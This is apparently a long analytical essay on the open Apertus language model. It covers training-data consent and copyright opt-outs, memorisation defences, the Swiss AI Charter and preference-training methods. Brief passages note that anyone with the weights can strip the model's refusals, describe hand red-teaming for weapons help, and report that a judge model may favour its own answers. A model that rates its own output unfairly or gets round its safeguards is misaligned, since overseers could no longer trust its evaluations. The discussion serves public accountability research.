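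A second difficulty is that hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training of Apertus, which took millions of processor hours on a national supercomputer. A model described as reproducible may therefore be reproducible by only a handful of institutions. Most checks need much less computing. Each of the four steps that extended the smaller model's context window used 50 to 63 billion tokens, about 1.5% of its continued pretraining. The team also reset the internal state of its training algorithm before each step, so a laboratory could repeat one with only the right checkpoint, the data and the code. Repeating a step would still be expensive for a newspaper or a citizens' group, and they will have to rely on universities that may have close ties to the developer.

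The Apertus team also keeps the criteria for some of its safety tests secret. In these tests, done before release, testers try by hand to get the model to help with weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse and several other kinds of harm, and a bad enough result can block the release. Xu and colleagues withhold the criteria because they could help people who want to misuse the model. This is a sound reason, since a list of what counts as useful help with a weapon is itself partly a guide. The team does publish the subjects it tests, gives outside evaluators early access, including to versions without refusals, and offers its review report on request. Those evaluators can challenge the team's judgement, but the wider public cannot tell how strict the criteria were. The promise that readers can trace every claim to a released file therefore doesn't hold for this part of the report, and Xu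 and colleagues should have said so explicitly.

Ananny and Crawford's point about power is the hardest to answer with more disclosure. A released training set may let a blogger discover that her pages were included despite an opt-out, but somebody still has to make the developer respond. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call their approach "trust but verify" and combine publication with third-party evaluation and legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter even for very open developers, because some facts don't appear in the released files. The Apertus team disclosed its discarded training run itself, but at a less candid developer an employee would have had to report it.

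## How can training data respect the law and the wishes of its owners?

In the EU, whether a developer may train on a blogger's pages without her permission depends mainly on a 2019 copyright directive. Developers copy texts before they train on them, and the directive has two exceptions that allow copying for "text and data mining" (automated analysis). Under Article 4, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved this use. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects.

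Public developers may therefore have more freedom than companies. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the research exception to LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled a public list of billions of captioned images, even though companies also trained on it. It is less clear whether the exception covers a university that releases a finished model for commercial use, as EPFL and ETH Zurich do with Apertus. The two universities honour opt-outs, so they don't need to resolve this question, and they may be giving website owners more than the law requires.

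The copyright policy that the AI Act requires of developers must respect Article 4 opt-outs. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out what such a policy involves. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- write the policy down, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it
- leave paywalls alone and avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers
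- obey robots.txt files and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
- take measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully
- name a contact for rights holders' complaints

### How the Apertus team prepares its data

For its first models, the Apertus team mostly reused text collections that others had published. The largest were FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, which covers 1,811 languages. The company Hugging Face had filtered both from Common Crawl's archive of web pages. The code came from a collection of permissively licensed programs. The people who assembled that collection had removed the files of programmers who objected.

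In their technical report on these models, EPFL and its partners give the most detail about licence review for the post-training data. A dataset needed a licence that allows redistribution and commercial use, such as CC BY or Apache 2.0. The team rejected datasets with unclear licences, non-commercial licences, or share-alike terms, which require anyone sharing an adapted version to use the same licence. Many datasets combine older ones. The team checked each component separately because whoever compiles a dataset can put a permissive licence on material they have no right to license.

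This kind of review achieves much less for web pages. FineWeb's licence covers Hugging Face's work in compiling the collection, but the text of each page still belongs to whoever wrote it. The Apertus team's claim that it used permissively licensed sources is therefore true of the collections but not of most pages in them. The team also applied the share-alike rule unevenly, since the last stage of pretraining included 33 billion tokens of Wikipedia, whose articles carry a share-alike licence.

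Most web authors therefore depend on the opt-out filter. The team selected the million English and the million non-English websites that had contributed the most text, and in January 2025 it downloaded the robots.txt file of every site it could reach. If a site blocked any of 11 named AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or blocked crawlers in general, the team deleted its pages from all crawls since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt, but only as the file stands on the day of the crawl, so its archive still contains pages collected before their owners objected.

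The team counts a block on any AI crawler as an objection to all of them, and this choice matters a great deal. Of the English documents it removed, 82% came from sites that blocked GPTBot and only 6% from sites that blocked the crawler of Ai2, another public developer. Site owners probably block the companies they have heard of, so a university that checked only for blocks on its own crawler would find hardly any objections.

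Next, the team searched the text for e-mail addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. Simple patterns can find such identifiers but miss a sentence that gives someone's name, home town and illness. The team skipped this step for mathematics and code, where too many harmless strings look like personal data.

Personal data that gets into a model is hard to delete later. A search engine can comply with a request under the EU's right to erasure by removing a link. In a language model, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains, the information is spread across the weights, with nothing connecting it to the original document. The data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that the weights therefore contain no personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* takes the stricter view that a model processes personal data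 unless its developer can reliably rule out that anyone could be identified. The stricter view seems safer because attackers can recover identifiable information from models.

The toxicity filter covers nine languages. For each language, the team trained a small classifier on labelled examples and deleted the 5% of documents that scored highest. It exempted code, mathematics and educational web pages because it considered them already filtered. A fixed share is easy to apply but arbitrary, because it removes harmless pages in a language with little toxic text and leaves abuse in a language with a lot. Text in the other 1,800 or so languages went into the training data without this filter. The team still had a good reason to filter before training, because it can't rely on the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove.

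Besides its register of versions and licences, the team publishes the download script, processing steps, licence filters and training stages for each image and audio dataset in version 1.5. According to Xu and colleagues, the team also records where it could not apply opt-outs.

### Does silence mean permission?

The opt-out filter treats owners who have posted no notice as willing. The Apertus team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file it could not get, and it did not check sites below the top million.

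Xu and colleagues show how much this choice affects the amount of data that remains. For version 1.5 they used MINT-1T, a very large public collection of web pages with their images. Excluding the sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the data, whereas admitting only sites that appear in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

The true share of opt-outs could be much higher than 2%, because well over nine-tenths of the collection comes from sites that the database doesn't cover. The figures therefore don't show that 98% of the owners posted no objection, let alone that they agreed. The 96% also doesn't measure how much data would be lost by requiring consent, since a site can be in the database without its owner having agreed to anything. A rule that required actual consent would probably have left almost nothing. The team could have reduced this uncertainty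 by downloading the robots.txt files of the remaining sites, which seems feasible for a group that had already tried up to two million.

The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in the 1970s that silence counts as consent only if people know their consent is in question, have enough time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer too much for objecting. A large newspaper with a legal department meets these conditions. A retired teacher who put her local history online in 2014 may well not know that developers will treat her silence as consent. If her pages are on a shared platform, she probably can't edit its robots.txt file. Applying opt-outs to old crawls gives owners more time, because a notice from 2024 also covers what they published in 2014, but it doesn't help people who have never heard of robots.txt.

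Rights holders object to the opt-out system on similar grounds. In July 2025 a coalition of European organisations for authors, publishers, musicians and film-makers called the Code of Practice and the Commission's related documents a missed opportunity to protect their work. Rights holders generally complain that opt-outs leave them to monitor the web for unauthorised use. A robots.txt file also applies to a website rather than a work, so a photographer can't use one to protect a picture on a client's site. Many rights holders also argue that lawmakers wrote the 2019 exception before generative AI became widespread and never meant it to cover chatbots.

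Companies complained that the Code is too demanding. Meta refused to sign it, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that departures from EU copyright law could slow down AI in Europe. Developers also argue that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of pages.

This last argument has some force for public developers. If they needed permission for every page, they would lose most of the text in smaller languages, where often no organisation can represent the authors, while large companies could still buy newspaper archives. But a developer that treats silence as consent should make objecting as easy as possible, and a file that many authors can't edit falls well short of that.

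### What the opt-out filter misses

Blocking crawlers doesn't remove the copies of a text on other people's sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured this for FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. Several of them also worked on Apertus. They looked for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or word fragments with pages from the New York Times website, which blocks AI crawlers. Such documents made up 0.354% of the collection before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, a drop of only about a quarter.

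The researchers inspected the remaining matches by hand and found that many were republished articles. The figures overstate the leak somewhat, because some matches have other explanations. The matching text from medicalxpress.com, for example, had itself come from other sources, and most matches with stackexchange.com were references to other websites. Still, a newspaper evidently can't keep its articles out of a training set by blocking crawlers on its own site. Fan and colleagues think that because copies remain elsewhere in the data, republication also helps explain why models lose so little general knowledge when developers remove news sites, a result discussed in a later section.

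The Apertus team can't apply the filter to some image datasets because the datasets' records give only the address of an image-hosting service or the name of an older dataset, not the page where the picture appeared. Xu and colleagues decline to treat the hosting service as the owner, which is sensible because its robots.txt file is weak evidence of what a photographer wants. They note the problem but keep the images, so the data may include pictures by photographers who objected on their own sites.

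Other objections come too late. The first Apertus models, released in September 2025, follow the opt-out notices in place in January 2025. Blocking has spread quickly since mid-2023, so many owners have probably objected after that January. For version 1.5, the team committed to excluding older copies of a page once its owner opts out. However, it made version 1.5 by continuing to train the weights of version 1.0, which already reflect whatever the model learned from the page, so opting out late does not undo the earlier training.

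Opt-outs are also impossible to trace once text has passed through another company's model. For the preference tuning of the first Apertus models, EPFL and its partners had five Llama and Qwen models write answers to several hundred thousand questions. Meta and Alibaba keep these models' training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whose work the answers draw on. For version 1.5, the team also replaced poor image captions with new ones written by open-weight models.

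The fine-tuning data for version 1.0 also included nearly 300,000 examples from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The team deleted the names of other developers from its data so that Apertus would not misstate its origin, but the answers still came from those developers' models. Meta's terms for the Llama versions in question require anyone who uses their output to improve another model to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. This requirement seems to cover Apertus, though it is unclear whether Meta could enforce it.

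### Skipping tokens to prevent copying

Since some protected text will always get through, the Apertus team also tries to stop its models from reciting it. Reciting is a separate legal risk. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that lyrics a model has memorised count as copies inside the model, and that the exception for data mining doesn't cover them. The same month, a London court found that an image model's weights did not contain copies of its training images. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and higher courts may rule differently.

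A company that runs a chatbot can block recited passages with a filter, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the filter out. The Apertus team therefore changed the training objective itself. It used a version of the Goldfish loss, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024. Ordinary pretraining averages −log p over every token in a text. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the average:

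L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability that the model with weights θ gives it after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the program skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

In the sentence "The ferry left Lausanne at dawn with nine crates of cheese", with each word treated as one token, the program might skip "nine" when it computes the loss. The loss is then the average over the other ten words. The model still receives "nine" as input when it predicts "crates", but training on this sentence doesn't correct its prediction of "nine" itself. After a hundred passes, the model may have memorized the other ten words. But to predict the word after "with", it can only use general patterns it has learned about ferries and English, and it may well produce "two".

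Apertus skips 2% of tokens, so most short sentences have no gap. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten. If the model has a 50% chance of guessing each of the ten correctly, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The method therefore protects long passages, but it doesn't stop a model from learning short phrases, facts or an author's style. It also doesn't affect whether the developer was allowed to copy the text.

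The gaps must fall in the same places each time a passage appears in training, or the model would learn from the second copy what it missed in the first. The program computes a number from a window of 50 tokens and looks it up in a fixed table of random values to decide whether to skip a token. The EPFL report at one point describes the choice as random for each batch, but its printed algorithm and its analysis of failures both rely on fixed gaps.

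To test the method, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the trained models the beginning of an extract and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The main measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the original's tokens that appear in the model's text in the same order. Even unrelated passages score about 0.18, because common words recur. The larger model scored 0.178 on unplanted extracts and 0.188 on those planted 128 times. The longest unbroken match grew from about five tokens to six or seven.

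In this test the model always chose the most probable next token, which made it repeat itself. That repetition alone could have lowered the scores, so the team ran the test again with random sampling. The text was then almost as varied as the originals, but the scores stayed at about 0.18.

The team didn't train a second 70-billion-parameter model without the Goldfish loss, so the test can't show how much the method reduced copying at that size. They did compare models trained with and without it at smaller sizes, up to eight billion parameters. The Goldfish loss kept copying low in all of them, though copying rose slightly in the largest model for the most frequently repeated extracts.

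The models did recite some texts, with 22 of the 10,672 extracts scoring 0.7 or more. All 22 came from classics such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. One extra line break changes the 50-token window and moves the gaps, so one copy supplies the words that another leaves out. The planted extracts had the same layout every time, so the main test measured the method under favourable conditions.

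Shakespeare is out of copyright, but the same weakness affects any text that many sites reproduce, such as song lyrics or news agency reports. These texts are also the most likely to get past the opt-out filter, because it works by website. Both protections are therefore weakest for the kind of text at issue in the Munich case. Version 1.5 uses the same method and settings and extends the method to images and audio, so the problem with near-identical copies presumably remains.

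### Using only text that comes with permission

Some projects don't treat an owner's silence as permission. The Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. Because anyone can copy an article and post it under an open licence, the compilers checked the thousand largest sites in their web data by hand and kept only the half or so where the licence clearly covered the text. They also excluded text written by models trained on unlicensed data, which avoids the problem with Llama and Qwen answers.

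Common Corpus, a project led by the French company Pleias, follows similar rules and contains about two trillion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion used for Apertus. A later section covers how such limits affect performance. Much of the text in Common Corpus is old, because copyright in Europe generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Digitised newspapers from the nineteenth century contain scanning errors. They also contain the prejudices of their time, so Pleias had to develop toxicity filters for them. The Apertus team later used some of the labelled examples from that work to train its own filters.

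An open licence is better evidence of permission than silence, but it is not consent to AI training. Someone who wrote for Wikipedia in 2008 agreed to let others reuse the text with credit, but had no chance to consider language models, which rarely credit anyone. An open licence can also conflict with an opt-out, as it does on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Its users publish their posts under a share-alike licence, so the Common Pile includes them. Its operator blocks AI crawlers, and the Apertus team excludes the site. It is unclear which project better respects the wishes of the people who wrote the answers.

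The GPT-NL team goes further for part of its data and asks the owners for permission. TNO agreed to share income from the model's licences with Dutch news publishers and the national news agency ANP, which is what the project means by "reciprocal". The owners know what TNO will do with their text, can set terms, and can withdraw, a combination that no opt-out system offers.

However, agreements only work with owners who are organised enough to sign one, such as dozens of newspapers represented by an association. People who wrote old forum posts have nobody to negotiate for them. Even the GPT-NL team found most of its text elsewhere, with its public corpus accounting for about 475 billion of its roughly 540 billion tokens. If these two figures are comparable, the text that TNO obtained by agreement makes up at most about an eighth of the training data.

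## Whose values should a publicly funded model follow?

Licences and opt-outs determine which texts a model learns from, but not how it should answer a parent who asks whether schools should let children skip certain lessons. In post-training, the developer has to reward some answers over others. A developer that rewards lists of arguments for and against still has to choose which arguments to include, and one that rewards refusals sides with people who think chatbots should not discuss the subject.

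Skipping post-training wouldn't make a model neutral. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of several language models with US opinion surveys. Base models, which have had no post-training, answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models tuned on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-off and well-educated people.

Even deciding which questions are contested requires judgement. For the first Apertus models, EPFL and its partners scored answers to contested questions against a charter and used a ready-made scoring model for the rest. A Qwen model from Alibaba sorted the questions and classed 16% as contested. Volunteers who labelled a test set agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items, and Qwen's accuracy against their labels was 73%. The instructions for Qwen give "What are the main causes of economic inflation?" as an example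 of a question with broad agreement across worldviews, but this seems to overestimate how much people agree about it.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus team wrote the charter itself and dated version 1.0 August 2025. It is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Most of it would suit any commercial chatbot. The model should be accurate and courteous, refuse dangerous requests, send people to a doctor or lawyer when they need one, and admit to being an AI. Article 10 requires that humans keep control and forbids the model from trying to preserve itself or seek power.

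Other parts are recognisably Swiss. The team started from the country's constitutional values, in which it includes neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Under Article 3, the model should avoid taking sides too soon and should distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking partisan positions. Under Article 7, it should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, favour local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

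These positions are mild, but still political. In 1989 the Swiss voted on a popular initiative to abolish their army, and 35.6% were in favour. If a voter had asked a chatbot about the proposal, one clause of Article 7 would have required it to give neutral information and another to nudge the voter towards gradual reform. Switzerland votes on popular initiatives regularly, so this conflict could easily arise.

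To find out whether the public agreed with the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the paid online panel Prolific and a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read the full text of each article as a "hypothetical principle" and rated how far AI chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Excluding neutral answers, the team reports average agreement of 97.3%, with the lowest figure, 92.6%, for the article on staying out of licensed professions. The team's table contains small errors that don't change the overall picture. Its 11 agreement rates average 96.4%, not 97.3%, and some of its percentages are too small to come from 163 people.

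The survey can't support the team's conclusion that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". Its respondents were online panellists and people who sign up for university studies, who don't represent the country as a whole. Few people oppose accuracy or courtesy, so a sample of Canadians or Koreans would probably have agreed as readily. Respondents also gave only one answer per article, so someone who liked the neutral information in Article 7 but disliked its gradualism had no way to show it.

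A second task, in which respondents ranked the articles by importance, is more informative. Verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin, and preventing harm and human agency also ranked highly. Collective decision-making, the most distinctively Swiss article, ranked among the lowest. The survey therefore gives good support to the parts of the charter that hardly anyone would dispute, but rather weak support to its distinctively Swiss parts.

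A better survey would also separate what people like from what they think should apply to everyone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people two AI constitutions and asked which they preferred personally, then which they would choose to govern AI for the whole US population. It asked another 50 people the same two questions about individual principles. A Swiss version could ask a student in Geneva whether a principle she likes should also apply to a farmer in Uri.

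### Other sources of values

A developer can ask the public to write the principles instead of approving a finished draft. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, to do this on Polis. People on this online platform vote on one another's statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the software grouped them by how they voted. The researchers turned statements with broad support across the groups into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers then trained one model on each. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

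Public input therefore seems to do little harm to performance. But the researchers reached consensus partly by leaving out statements on which the opinion groups disagreed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) lists among the omissions one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model still has to answer questions about taxes or compulsory vaccination, where this disagreement matters most, and the public constitution provides little guidance on them.

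*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process is also a kind of majority rule. Requiring support across opinion groups protects minorities to some extent, but only those large enough for the software to detect as a group.

A developer can collect people's reactions to actual answers instead of asking them for principles. For the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and rate the replies. Which models were rated highest depended partly on where the raters lived. PRISM documents disagreement very well but can't determine whose preferences should prevail. Ratings also capture what people enjoy reading, which can include flattery.

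The Apertus team cites these differences between countries as a reason for having its own charter. It also used PRISM's questions about values and controversies in training, but it had models write new answers and scored those against the charter, so the PRISM participants' ratings had no influence on the result.

Human-rights law has the advantage that neither the developer nor the current government wrote it. No state voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, although eight abstained, and Anthropic drew on it for the first constitution for its Claude models. The Declaration clearly prohibits torture, but it gives no guidance on policy questions such as inheritance tax. Rights can also conflict, as free expression and protection from incitement often do, and courts in different countries resolve these conflicts differently.

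Companies have written the most detailed documents. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. Both cover many hard cases that the Swiss charter leaves open, and both call for even-handedness on political topics by default. Anyone may reuse the text, so a public developer could borrow a good deal from them. But the companies decide what the documents say and when they change. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and revised the Model Spec in response, but it chose which suggestions to adopt.

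### Should a state-funded body decide?

The main objection to a public charter is that the state shouldn't shape the views built into a tool its citizens rely on. A chatbot in schools and town halls could influence people in private conversations that no opposition party or journalist sees. Companies that set a model's values also influence its users, but people can switch to another company's model, whereas residents usually can't choose which model their municipality uses.

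A claim about a model's values can be checkable without being legitimate, as China's rules show. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test for compliance. Among other things, providers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those used in the test. These requirements are precise and public, but they also protect the ruling party from criticism.

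The US case is milder because the executive order of July 2025 covers government purchases, not what the public may use. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the dogma that models should not favour, so the president defined neutrality partly by naming his opponents' ideas. In the 2023 experiment with Polis, the statement that developers should not train AI on DEI principles had failed for lack of support. The order is narrower than that statement, but the contrast shows that a government's idea of neutrality can be far from the public's.

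To be distinguished from such cases, a legitimate charter would have to be published, be independent of the government of the day, and provide an amendment procedure and a right to object.

Publication is necessary because people can't object to principles they can't read. But publication doesn't distinguish the Swiss charter from the Chinese rule or the US order, since all three are public.

The Swiss charter does much better on independence. University staff wrote it, and the Swiss constitution protects academic freedom, although the federal government appoints the ETH Board, which helps fund Apertus. Residents seem to care about the difference between universities and government. The EPFL AI Center surveyed 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland and found that 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 42% trusted the Swiss authorities. EPFL is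 itself a university and had an interest in this result, but the gap is large.

The choice of judge model is a weaker point. Imanol Schlag (2026), one of the project's leads, writes in a slide deck that a diverse set of strong open-weight models judges answers by the charter. However, the technical reports on versions 1.0 and 1.5 each name only one judge for training on the charter, a Qwen model in both cases. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has to follow the Chinese rule in its own services, so a model whose maker is subject to political censorship has been used to interpret Swiss neutrality. Whether this affects the scores would have to be tested, but the team could reduce the concern by using judges from several countries.

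The charter doesn't yet have a proper amendment procedure. In 2025 the team announced that it would open the text to broad participation, but it didn't set a date or say who would decide. Apertus 1.5 came out more than a year later with the same charter.

A citizens' assembly drawn from all language regions could go through the charter clause by clause. It would need the power to change the text because, as the ethicist Ning Wang argues in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, representation achieves little without decision-making power. EPFL has experience with this format. In November 2025 it held an assembly on AI in general, in which 40 people deliberated over two weekends. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* explains that the organisers chose them from survey respondents who had expressed interest, with a mix of cantons, ages, education levels and degrees of political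 interest. An outside association, Demoscan, ran the discussions.

Xu and colleagues write that an organisation that objects to a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. This is realistic for a university or a large company, because the charter stage for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model took only two hours on 128 processors. Retraining doesn't help a resident who finds a municipal chatbot one-sided. In Switzerland, viewers who think a broadcast programme was unfair can complain to an ombudsman and then to an independent authority. A similar body could hear complaints about public chatbots.

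### One country's charter in 1,000 languages

Apertus learned from text in more than 1,000 languages, and most speakers of those languages have no say in Swiss politics. Xu and colleagues call pluralism, meaning broad coverage of languages and cultures, a founding goal of the project. But a model can be fluent in Catalan and still answer from a Swiss point of view.

The charter gives users abroad some protection, since it says the model should avoid privileging one culture over another and shouldn't treat one region's rules as universal. Other parts suit users abroad less well. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a home computer, reports on its page *apertus 2509* that the model's chatbot instructions include emphasising consensus-building and federalist principles. Hardly anyone in Switzerland objects to federalism, but political parties in Spain fight over it. A Spanish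 user can delete the instruction but can't remove whatever the model learned from the charter in training.

In Apertus's defence, users abroad will get somebody's values from any chatbot, and they can at least read the ones Apertus is meant to follow. Wang warns that the model's ethics could drift each time someone adapts it, and she wants mechanisms that carry Swiss values through every layer. That makes sense for a Swiss hospital or ministry, but a developer in Senegal may be adapting the model because they want it to follow different values.

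In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three forms of pluralism for AI models: Overton, steerable and distributional. A public developer would have to do quite different things to achieve each one.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. The Swiss charter includes a similar principle, that the model should acknowledge multiple viewpoints and integrate them fairly. A developer taking this approach would have to say who decides which views are reasonable and test whether answers leave any out. This is difficult across borders, because the range of acceptable views on a topic such as same-sex marriage differs a great deal between Zurich and Kampala.

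A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or deployer selects, such as that of a religious tradition or a political philosophy. The developer would have to train it on many value systems and define limits that no setting can override. Work on the first Apertus models produced some data that could be used for this. For contested questions, the team had other models answer as people from a collection of 200,000 invented personas, but it then scored all the answers against one charter, which rewarded a single set of values. People may also use steering to hear only what they already believe.

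In a distributionally pluralistic model, the probability of each answer matches the share of a population that would give it. If 60% of Swiss adults support a measure, the model would support it in about 60% of its replies. This is useful to researchers who want to test a survey before paying to run it. But someone asking for advice would in effect get the opinion of a randomly chosen person, including that person's prejudices. The developer would also need good opinion data for each population, which doesn't exist for speakers of most of the 1,000 languages.

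For a public model used in many countries, steerability seems the most promising of the three. The developer could fix a small core of safety rules and human rights for everyone, have the model present a range of views on contested questions by default, and let deployers elsewhere replace the specifically Swiss clauses.

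## How is a charter trained into a model, and how can one tell whether it worked?

The simplest way to apply a charter is to paste it into the instructions a model receives before each conversation. But the text takes up part of the context window, and anyone who runs the model can delete it. The default instructions for Apertus 1.5 contain only the model's name, origin and abilities, so if the charter affects the model's answers, it does so through the weights.

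Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced training from written principles in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. In their method, a model answers a question, criticises its own answer against a principle and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements about harmfulness, so people write a short list of principles instead of judging many thousands of answers. The Apertus team has used related techniques for both stages, scoring answers in version 1.0 and writing criticisms of them in version 1.5.

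### Scoring answers in version 1.0

For the first Apertus models, EPFL and its partners used a judge model with the charter to score answers to contested questions and a general scoring model for the rest. The two models' scales were unrelated, so the same number could mean a good answer on one and a poor answer on the other.

The training algorithm, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), avoids this problem by using ranks. Simon Matrenok and colleagues, mostly at EPFL, published it in 2025. For each question, the developer samples answers from the model as it was before this stage, called the reference model, and scores them. The quantile q of a new answer is the share of these reference answers that score no higher. An answer that equals or beats 80% of them has q = 0.8, whichever model did the scoring. QRPO then computes how probable the answer should become:

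π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(q/β) / Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to question x, π* is the target, and β sets how far the model may move from the reference. Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. With raw scores, nobody can calculate Z exactly, because that would require scoring every possible answer. With ranks, Z has a simple formula, because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

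If β is 0.1, for example, the best answer becomes ten times as probable, an answer with q = 0.8 becomes about 1.35 times as probable, and a middling answer becomes about a fifteenth as probable. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to these targets.

Ranks only compare the model's answers with each other. If all its answers to a question about the army are one-sided, the least one-sided still gets the top rank. A single score also doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

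### Preference training without the charter

In version 1.5 the team replaced QRPO with two stages, and only the later one uses the charter. The earlier stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It needs pairs of answers to the same question, one better (y₊) and one worse (y₋), and minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)])

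The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when training has raised the better answer's probability, relative to the reference model, much more than the worse answer's. Z cancels out because both answers are to the same question, so there is no need to compute it.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team first built a fixed set of 245,898 pairs of answers. Xu and colleagues report that 24 models of very different sizes answered each question, and a large Qwen model rated every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each question, the team paired the answer that had the highest average rating with the one that had the lowest. Adding up their figures by model shows that Qwen models wrote about 76% of the higher-rated answers, and the smallest EuroLLM model wrote 38% of the lower-rated ones.

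The judge was one of the 24 models and wrote 21.6% of the better answers, more than any other model, although a larger Qwen model had a slightly higher average score. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that the judge favoured its own answers. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own text higher. But the judge is also one of the strongest models in the pool, so it would have won often anyway.

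Both Apertus models then went through an online version of DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers itself. The smaller model wrote 12 answers to each question, and the larger one wrote 8. A smaller Qwen model rated the answers for helpfulness alone, and each Apertus model trained on its highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question.

### Written feedback on the charter

The charter comes in with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Jonas Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026. Suppose a user asks how to find out whether his wife is having an affair, and the model's answer begins "Install a tracking app on her phone". The charter stage then works as follows:

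1. A judge model receives the question, the answer and the full charter, and writes one or two sentences of advice. In this case it might write that the answer should warn against secret tracking and suggest talking to her.
2. The program adds this advice to the question and gives both to a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and computes, at each position, how probable every possible next token would have been given the advice.
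3. The program adjusts the model's weights to bring its own probabilities, computed without the advice, closer to the teacher's.

The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log[p(v)/t(v)], where p(v) is the model's probability for token v and t(v) is the teacher's. If the model gives "Install" a probability of 0.30 at the start of the answer and the teacher gives it 0.05, that word contributes 0.30 × log 6, or about 0.54, to the loss. Training reduces the loss by making the word less probable. To save computing, the program compares only the 64 most probable tokens and groups the rest.

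With this method, the model receives a correction at every token, whereas QRPO gives it one number for the whole answer. The method works only if the model can already improve an answer when told what is wrong with it. It trains the model to make such improvements by default, but can't teach it an understanding of federalism it lacks.

The team used 8,354 English questions and 117 training steps. Each step used 64 questions with 16 answers to each, for a total of about 120,000 answers across all steps. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, was a fiftieth of the rate in preference training. The team kept the stage short so that it wouldn't damage the model's other abilities.

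The judge was again a Qwen model. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. This version scored higher on the charter test (73.2%, compared with 67.4% with Qwen as judge) but roughly 3% lower on mathematics, so the team kept Qwen. The previous section raised the concern that Alibaba's model was interpreting Swiss neutrality. The team could have removed Qwen from this stage with a modest loss in mathematics, although the self-critical version would still have carried over preferences learned from Qwen's ratings in the stage before.

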